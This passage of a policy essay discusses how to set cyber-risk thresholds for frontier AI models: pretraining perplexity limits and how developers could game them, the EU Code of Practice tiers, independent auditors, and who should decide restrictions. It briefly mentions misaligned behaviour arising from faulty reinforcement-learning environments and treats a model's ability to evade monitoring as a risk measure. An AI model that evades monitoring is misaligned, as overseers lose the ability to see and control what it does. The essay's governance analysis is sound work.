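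His second objection, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a company could game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on text containing Z because it gives that letter zero probability. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

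Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as part of a wider scheme. They expect the industry could correct obvious gaming over time, and that a third party could easily build a shared set of test data. At present each company uses its own, so their figures aren't comparable. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit applied, then advance very quickly once it ended. But they think the delay would probably still be worthwhile.

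Perplexity also can't distinguish a model that is good at hacking from one that is good at chemistry, which is a weakness for cyber tiers. It wouldn't reflect the security training that OpenAI gives its Cyber models after pretraining. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and therefore the same perplexity, so perplexity can't help decide who should get which version.

Loss could still help a developer decide when to test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using computing power to pick out models that may need attention, then comparing each with a reference model. A sharp fall in loss could also flag a model, which the developer could then keep isolated until cyber tests were complete. A steady loss shouldn't excuse a model from testing, given how far o3 surpassed GPT-4o. A modest amount of computing power shouldn't excuse it either. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in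 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model.

Kaplan would use three measures in addition to loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most relevant to cyber risk, whether the model is operating inside a developer's systems or in a victim's network. Altman and Brockman also want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but did not say where to set it.

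### The tiers in the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, takes a more flexible approach. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and requires signatories to always assess certain risks, including cyber offence.

Signatories define their own risk tiers for cyber offence, but the Code requires the tiers to be measurable and based on capabilities. Signatories may also include a model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other measures. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The Code also applies a legal version of "cannot rule out" by requiring a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation or bypassed safeguards.

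The rule about an unreached tier is especially useful because it requires developers to describe the next danger before a model reaches it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tier above Critical, so its two cyber tiers alone would no longer satisfy the rule for Astra. A phrase like "many hardened real-world critical systems" is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that tiers be measurable.

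METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might apply the Code. METR placed the text in the public domain, so smaller companies can adapt it. But neither the Code nor a shared template sets a common level of cyber capability, so two signatories could comply with quite different thresholds, and a customer or regulator would have trouble comparing their tiers.

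### Who should decide

Developers know their models best and can act within hours. But they bear most of the cost of a restriction and only part of the cost of an attack. In the illustration above, a developer that expected to bear a tenth of the $1 billion harm would restrict its model only if the probability of that harm exceeded 20%, not 2%. Competition also discourages restrictions. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Concern for reputation or for the public can outweigh these incentives, as when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview though no rule required it to, but there is no guarantee that it will.

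Even the industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, says in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse", and it doesn't claim that companies can make that decision alone.

Outside verification would deal with part of the problem. Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside AI companies to check measurements on models that outsiders can't use, and Larsen and colleagues want competent auditors who can read training code and data. These auditors can establish whether a score is correct or a filter works, but their findings have little effect if the developer is free to ignore them. AISI could not confirm OpenAI's repair to GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI released the model anyway. A verifier needs at least the power to delay a release until it completes an agreed check.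 This would sometimes hold up a safe model, particularly while qualified testers are so scarce, so the check should have a deadline and a narrow purpose.

A government can bind every developer under its jurisdiction, consider people who will never be customers, and use intelligence about attackers that companies lack. But the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed how badly government control can work without a published threshold or an explanation. Governments have conflicts of interest too. The NSA decides which models count as covered under the June executive order and also conducts cyber operations. A government may also give little weight to defenders in other countries, who can lose access to a model just as suddenly as its own citizens.

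The decision would best be divided among legislators, independent testers and developers. Legislators should set the acceptable level of risk in public, with a right of appeal to the courts, because it determines how much danger other people must accept. Independent testers should establish what the model and its safeguards can do. The developer should be free to restrict a model immediately on its own suspicion, but should need an outside check before lifting the restriction.
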